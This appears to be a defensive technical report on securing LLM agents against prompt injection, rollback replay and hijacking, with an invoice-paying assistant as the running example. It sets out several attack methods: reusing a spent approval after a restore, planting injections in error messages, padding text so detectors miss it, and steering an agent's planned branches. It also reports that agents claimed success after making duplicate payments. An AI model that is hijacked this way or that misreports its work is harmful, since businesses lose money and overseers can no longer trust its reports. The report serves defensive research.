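In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe semantic rollback attacks, which exploit a restore to make an agent repeat an action or reuse a spent approval. They tested reuse with a single-use approval, which the agent regained after a rollback. A server that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again in both trials, while a server that kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt. The record of use therefore has to be stored where the rollback doesn't change it.

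Even without a rollback, one approval can trigger an action several times if several copies of a program resume at once. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) resumed multiple processes from the same pending approval in LangGraph, and the approved action ran once for every process in 36 of 40 test settings. Khan's fix requires each process to claim the approval in a shared database before anything runs, and only the first claim succeeds.

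Approvals can also conflict with each other after a rollback. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The school approves one purchase, and the agent authorizes payment to one supplier. The agent then returns to an earlier checkpoint to compare a second supplier. If it looks only at the restored files, it might request approval again or pay the second supplier too.

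The proposed solution is an execution record that the agent cannot modify. When the restored agent repeats its request for approval, the program uses the record to recognize the same purchase and reuses the existing authorization instead of creating a second one. This requires an explicit link between each call and its purchase, because the wording of a call is not enough to identify the purchase. The method also needs a list of the relevant calls and the sequences in which they may occur, which is practical for paying an invoice but hard for an open-ended request.

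### Keys that make a repeated request harmless

Payment companies have long had to handle customers' computers sending the same request twice. Their usual solution is an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request. The service carries out the request for each key at most once, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the original result.

Checking whether the first request worked is a weaker solution. Suppose a payment request times out and the agent finds no payment in the bank's records. The request may have been lost, or it may still be on its way. The agent can't tell which, so if it always resends after a lost request, it will sometimes pay twice. Li (2026) proves this in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* and measures how often it happens. When a request was still on its way, six of the strongest models caused a duplicate in 56% of trials. Offering keys for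 every action reduced the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. In 90% of the trials with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

Keys prevent duplicates only if the agent reuses the same one. In Li's experiments agents nearly always did, and none of the 432 retries with the original key caused a duplicate. In *ACRFence*, the agent made up a new reference number after every restore, and all ten trials ended in a duplicate transfer. Li's agents probably reused the key because it was still in their context, whereas the rollback had removed it from the *ACRFence* agent's context. The surrounding program should therefore assign the key and store it outside the checkpoint.

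Choosing a good key is hard. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined what agents did after their own code failed partway through, with no attacker and no simulated fault. They estimate that 24.6% of these recoveries left some harm behind. Two-thirds of the harmful ones repeated an action, and the rest deleted data or did something wrong for the first time, such as ordering the wrong product.

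Trofimov and Novikov then found that a key computed from the content of each request would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But it would also have matched legitimate repeats, such as putting an item back in a cart after emptying it, in 30 of the runs they examined. In a small pilot with one model, letting the model choose the key did not measurably reduce harm.

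A better key identifies the obligation the action fulfills. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) gives the example of a refund labeled with its order number. If two different refunds share a key by mistake, the second fails with a visible error. In a design from *Mnemosyne* (2026), the program rejects a second charge for the same hotel deposit even if the agent attaches a new payment key, because the deposit has not changed.

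Many services don't accept a key. In *UndoBench* (2026), simply retrying after a lost confirmation caused a duplicate in all 400 trials on workflows that had neither keys nor a database rule against duplicates. For such services, the program has to hold the retry until someone establishes whether the first request went through.

### Records outside the checkpoint

An idempotency key prevents a second payment, but the restored agent may still not know whether the first one went through. Xu (2026) tested this problem in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* by interrupting an agent's actions at chosen points. A system with keys, a permanent log of actions and a check with the outside service on what happened produced no duplicates in 200 trials, compared with 117 for each of three simpler systems. Without that check, the system still produced no duplicates, but it could not determine the outcome in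 any of 100 crashes that followed a successful action.

The full system handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one, which hardly matters for a company that makes a few dozen payments a day. A bigger concern is that when Xu made the system fail to write its records, 75 of 100 trials ended with the outcome unresolved.

The outbox is a natural place for this log. Cordon (Chen et al.) stores a key and a release status with each entry, so that restarting after a crash doesn't send the entry twice. But if the checkpoint includes the outbox, a rollback marks released entries as pending again.

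Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, which would compare each new action after a restore with a log of earlier ones. If the new action means the same thing as an earlier one, the agent receives the recorded reply and the action isn't repeated. If it differs in substance, for example by naming another recipient, ACRFence blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. The researchers haven't built it yet, and an attacker might fool the language model that would do the comparing. After a hijacking, a recorded reply may also contain the attacker's text, so the new agent should learn from the log only that the action took place.

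Restoring all the agent's own state to the same moment prevents missing and inconsistent parts. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), this includes removing the abandoned steps from the session history and clearing state left on the server that runs the model.

Even a complete restore often fails to fix the original problem. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model analyze 95 failed runs that involved ordinary mistakes. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. The researchers also compared eight recovery systems and studies, and concluded that recovery still depends on how the outside service treats actions the agent has already released.

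### The accounts assistant's payment

Here is how the repairs apply to the $2,000 payment that the bookkeeper approved at 4:30.

| Repair | What the company does | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| One-time approval | The payment service ties the approval to one invoice, amount and account, and marks it as used at 6 p.m. | The restored assistant using it again |
| Idempotency key | The surrounding program builds the key from the supplier and the invoice number | A repeated request moving money twice |
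| Log outside the checkpoint | The program records the release and corrects the restored ledger from that record | The assistant treating the invoice as unpaid |
| Fresh check of authority | The program confirms just before release that the supplier is not blocked and the account is still approved | An old approval overriding a newer decision |
| Restoring all parts together | The program returns the context, ledger, memories and saved check results to 4:35 | A check result ending up with a different version of the invoice |

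Any of the first three would stop the double payment, but each has a gap. If the program crashes after the bank accepts the payment but before the log records it, the key still blocks a second payment. If the bank doesn't accept keys, the one-time approval still blocks it.

These repairs do not stop forged invoices. A forged invoice with a new number gets a new key and, if the bookkeeper believes it, a new approval. The repairs can also block a legitimate payment after a successful attack. If the hijacked assistant paid the attacker for a genuine invoice, the company's later payment to the real supplier would use the same key with a different account number, and a typical payment service would reject it. The log would also list the invoice as paid. The bookkeeper would have to mark the first payment as fraudulent and issue a new approval and a new key. The assistant should not be able to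 do this itself, because another injection could cause it to do so.

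## Testing the assembled defense

To find out whether an attacker will get the supplier list, a company has to attack the accounts assistant with the whole defense running, then measure what the attacker achieved and how much overhead the defense added. Testing the monitor, outbox, checkpoints and reset separately isn't enough, because an accurate monitor may still raise its alarm one step too late, and a fast rollback may restore a poisoned memory.

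### What to measure

| Measure | What the company would count |
|---|---|
| Harm before the alarm | Payments that reached the attacker, and emails or web requests that carried secrets out |
| Detection delay | Steps between the hijacking and the alarm |
| Harm left after the reset | False account numbers still in the ledger, in memories or with other agents |
| Clean tasks interrupted | Harmless invoices that a false alarm stopped or delayed |
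| Work lost | Correct ledger entries that the rollback erased |
| Time to restore | Minutes from the alarm until a clean assistant is processing invoices |

Database operators already set targets for the last two rows. A recovery-point objective limits how much recent work a failure may destroy, and a recovery-time objective limits how long the system may be down. Ding and colleagues recommend the same targets for agents that keep information between tasks. They propose that testers damage an agent's state, for instance with poisoned memories or half-finished writes, and measure how often recovery succeeds, how much state is lost and what recovery costs.

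Most published tests cover only the detector. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. One of the paper's own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions contained a hijacking, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every true one. The share of alarms that were true would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks.

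Even a perfect detector score would leave most of the table blank. These detectors read the log after the session ends, so a hijacking counts as detected even if the attacker has already stolen money.

A good score on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt DriftNet from its published design. Their version had an AUROC of 0.998 on the kind of synthetic runs it was trained on, but 0.481 on AgentDojo, which is no better than chance. AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request, reached 0.930 on AgentDojo without training on either benchmark. Meta had already evaluated it on AgentDojo, so that score may be a little high.

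### How much harm comes before the alarm

Suppose the monitor has a probability d of catching each hijacked step before it takes effect, and the attacker's irreversible action comes at step m after the hijacking. The action goes through only if the monitor misses all m steps. If the misses are independent, the chance of that is:

(1 − d)ᵐ

With d = 0.5, an attack that leaks the supplier list in its first step succeeds half the time, while one that needs five steps succeeds 3% of the time.

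Misses are rarely independent, though. A forged notice that looks genuine at step one will still look genuine at step five. Suppose the monitor is blind to a share b of attacks and catches each step of the others with probability d. The chance becomes:

b + (1 − b)(1 − d)ᵐ

| Step of the irreversible action (m) | Independent misses, d = 0.5 | Monitor also blind to 20% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
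| 2 | 25% | 40% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 22.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20.1% |

After about five steps, extra time barely helps, because nearly all the attacks that still succeed are ones the monitor can't detect. A company can look for such a blind spot by plotting the share of hijacked test runs that have raised no alarm after each step. If the curve levels off well above zero, its height there is an estimate of b.

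The value of m depends on the attack. In EchoLeak, a single answer leaked the data, so m was 1. *ChainWatch* (2026), a design for detecting multi-step attacks, cites documented examples that took four to seven tool calls. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studied a longer attack, in which an attacker plants fragments of a harmful program that combine only after the agents finish. At its most sensitive setting, its detector raised its first alarm a median of six steps after the first fragment appeared, which was early enough because the fragments had not yet combined. If the harm had come five steps after the first fragment, the detector would have been too late at least half the time.

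Holding outward actions raises m, because the leak happens when the email leaves, not when the assistant asks to send it. Suppose the assistant requests the email in its first hijacked step and takes nine more steps before the ten-minute hold ends. Then m rises from 1 to 10, and the chance of a leak in the last column of the table falls from 60% to 20.1%. This works only if the later steps give the monitor something to detect. If the injection is in the week's last invoice, the assistant may stop working right after requesting the email, which would leave m at 1.

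Reducing the remaining 20% requires a check that misses different attacks than the monitor does. If a validator would catch 90% of attacks whether or not the monitor catches them, the chance of a leak falls to 2%. A phone call to the supplier is nearly that independent, but a second language model reading the same forged notice is not.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an AI agent that writes software and might be working against its developers. Shutting the agent down after its code is in use may be too late, so the paper proposes that no code be deployed until it passes review. If reviewers find a problem afterward, the paper proposes tracing everything the agent has contributed since its last clean baseline and withdrawing those contributions until someone has rechecked them.

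### Why fixed attack sets overstate protection

The estimate of d is only as good as the attacks used to produce it, and researchers often use a fixed set written before the defense existed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to each of twelve published defenses and defeated most of them, although the original papers had reported near-zero attack success for most of the twelve.

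Newer tests show that even a weak attacker can find gaps. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a language model six rounds to improve each injection. The model received only each version's success rate, not the identity of the defense. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent and a filter called PIGuard as the defense, AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded, but the improved injections succeeded 28.0% of the time. Success also depended on how much the user's request left open. PIGuard let through 17.3% of attacks when the request specified the action and all its details, but 54.2% when it told the agent to do whatever a document said. "Process the week's invoices" falls between these, because the bookkeeper chooses the action but the invoice supplies the amount and the account.

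Monitors have the same problem. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), an attacker who targeted a known activation probe cut its detection rate by about half but had almost no effect on a separate text classifier. Qin and colleagues found that BASIS was weakest against attacks aimed at the probe that predicts whether an injection will work, although its two probes together still gave useful protection. Some detectors fail with much less effort. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each injected text, one simple detector's detection rate fell from 77% to 3% because it had learned to associate short tool outputs with attacks. They did not check whether the longer injections would still hijack an agent.

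Collecting more attacks doesn't necessarily help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model on successful attacks from one of two automated tools. The model trained on 7,132 attacks was later hijacked in as many as 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the model trained on 4,282. The researchers think the larger collection mostly repeated a few tricks in different words. A company should therefore count how many techniques it has tested rather than how many attack texts.

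The test should also vary where the injected text appears. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents identical injected text in three places. With GPT-5.4-mini, the attack succeeded 8.9% of the time in a static file, 35.6% in a log and 93.3% in an error message that came back when the agent ran something. A test that hides text only in invoices could miss an attack through the error messages of a supplier's payment website.

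### A test plan

The test attacker should know how the defense works and be able to try again. When He and colleagues tested AttriGuard, for example, the attacker also saw which tool calls the defense blocked and had 200 tries per case. Against the accounts assistant, the attacker should target the parts of the defense that detector tests leave out. It could send an invoice at 5:55 p.m., wait until the clean checkpoints expire, provoke false alarms, or save a memory that survives the reset. The tester should leave the malicious source running during the recovery, because an attacker who controls a website can send the same text again after the assistant restarts.

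As controls for each attack, the company should run the same invoices without the injection and with harmless text that resembles an injection, including genuine notices of new bank details. Kale and Vishwanath recommend choosing a false-alarm budget, then reporting how many successful attacks the monitor stops within it. They also recommend comparing the monitor with a baseline that doesn't use the model. For the whole defense, the company should record how many clean invoices the assistant finishes and how long they take, because a false alarm may delay an invoice without stopping it.

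The company also has to find out what happens when the monitor fails. The tester can switch it off and raise the alarm by hand after the hijacked assistant has taken one, three, five or ten more steps, or never raise it. The results show how much harm each delay allows, and whether the outbox and the fixed rules stop any of it by themselves. Real hijackings of a model as resistant as GPT-6 Astra are too rare for this test, so the tester can script the assistant to carry out the attacker's instructions. The scripted version tests everything that happens after an attack succeeds, but not how often attacks succeed.

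*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) takes a similar shortcut with BackBench, a benchmark that starts agents after harm has occurred. The agents must repair the harm within a set number of steps, and people then choose the better of two attempts. These comparisons can reveal a poor recovery that a pass/fail check would miss, such as one that deletes a week of someone's work along with the attacker's file.

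### Restore drills

A restore drill is a rehearsal of the reset. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that a rollback procedure should be tested, because restoring an old prompt may not be enough to get an agent working again. The saved state may also need the matching tool versions, settings and memory format. A month-old checkpoint of the accounts assistant is no use if the current ledger software can't read it.

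The drill should include an attack on the backups. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) compared backups the agent could reach with protected ones it couldn't. Both kinds could repair ordinary corruption, but only the protected ones survived when the attack also destroyed the backups within the agent's reach. They restored exact, working copies after all eight attacks tested. By design, every successful restore also erased the one legitimate change the researchers had made after the backup. A drill should therefore include some legitimate work done after the backup, so the company can count what a restore loses.

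Removing poisoned memories without losing good ones is harder. In *MemSecBench* (2026), 86.3% of repairs after a successful poisoning passed the test for removing the harmful memory, but only 62.5% passed the test for keeping the harmless ones, and 56.1% passed both. A company that checked only whether the false account number was gone would have counted many of the damaging repairs as successes.

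*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds that a rollback is complete only when it has repaired everything derived from the bad state, including what other agents copied. In a drill, the tester can plant a recognizable fake account number, let the assistant work for a day, reset it, and then search everywhere for the number. The restored parts must also match one another. Wu and colleagues showed that a rollback can pair an old file with a "passed" result from a newer version, so the tester should change a file, restore it, and confirm that the assistant has to repeat its checks.

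### Designs that limit what untrusted text can do

Some defenders would rather build agents that an injection can't redirect. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this, based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
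|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice, if the attacker's text is in the request itself |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before reading outside text | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and can return only a restricted answer, such as a number | Make that answer false |
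| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never sees outside text; another reads the text but has no tools | Change the values that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that makes all the tool calls | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The program deletes the user's request from the context once it is no longer needed | Influence whatever happens before the deletion |

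CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the "code, then execute" pattern. For the accounts assistant, a planning model would see the bookkeeper's request but no invoices. It would write a program that extracts the supplier, amount and account from each invoice, updates the ledger, queues the payment and emails a confirmation. A second model, which has no tools, would read the invoices and fill in those values. An injected instruction to send out the supplier list would have no effect, because the program contains no such step.

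Control-flow integrity means that outside text can affect which of the planned branches a program takes but can't add new actions. The text can still supply false values, so a program that pays the account on each invoice will pay the attacker's account if the invoice lists it. CaMeL tracks where each value came from, so it can refuse account numbers taken from emails, but only if someone writes a policy that tells it to.

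The guarantee can also break when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that one CaMeL agent could put outside text into its request to another, which then treated that text as an instruction from its user. They closed this gap by passing instructions and data separately.

Attackers can exploit the planned branches of agents that operate a screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) showed that a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could make such an agent follow its planned branch for closing cookie notices and end up on the attacker's website. In a newer design, described in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), the system consults the user during planning when only untrusted content could supply a value that matters for security.

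### What the restrictions cost

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in groups of agents built on five models. On their version of AgentDojo, it reduced average attack success from 12.9% to 0.2%, and the separate data channel reduced it to zero. On another benchmark, made up of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The security benefit came mostly from the older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the attacks were fixed, and an adaptive attacker would probably do better.

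In the AutoDojo tests, Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of ten defenses overall, but on four of five models it also reduced performance on harmless tasks more than any other defense. Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL for agents that operate a screen kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

Least privilege, which gives the agent only the permissions its task needs, is usually easier to add to an existing agent. Progent enforces it by checking each tool call against a set of rules. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) found that Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and that an attack designed to make it widen its rules succeeded no more often. But task completion under attack fell from 45% to 27%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls.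 The researchers work for a security company that builds tools of this kind, and they tested only one small model, which also wrote the rules. With stronger models, Ma and colleagues measured a loss of at most seven points on harmless tasks.

A rough calculation shows when restriction is worth its cost. If it leaves 134 of every 1,000 harmless invoices for a person to handle, in line with the 13.4-point drop, and each takes $5 of someone's time, restriction costs $670 per 1,000 invoices. If the company relies on detection instead and 22.5% of hijackings still cause a $2,000 loss, each hijacking costs an average of $450. Restriction therefore breaks even at about 1.5 hijackings per 1,000 invoices. An assistant that obeys 0.21% of injections would have to read about 700 of them to be hijacked that often. If the loss were $200,000, restriction would break even at about seven injections.

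The calculation assumes that restriction prevents every loss, and it leaves out the cost of false alarms and resets. It probably also overstates the cost of restriction to this company, because processing invoices is more predictable than most benchmark tasks.

The case for restriction is strongest when the steps are known in advance and one mistake would be irreversible and expensive. With m = 1, a monitor has only one chance to catch the attack, whereas withholding a permission works even if the attack goes unrecognized. Detection and reset are better suited to work such as investigating a disputed bill, where the assistant has to read each reply before deciding what to do next, and most of its mistakes affect files that a checkpoint can restore.

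The company could send routine invoices through a fixed program that pays only confirmed accounts, and have a more flexible assistant investigate disputes without access to the payment tool or the supplier list. The assistant would still need a monitor, checkpoints and an outbox, because it can write to suppliers and edit notes that the company relies on. The fixed program needs checkpoints too, since an invoice can still put a false amount in the ledger. The program should treat anything the assistant passes to it as data, so that an injection in a disputed bill can't become an instruction to pay it.
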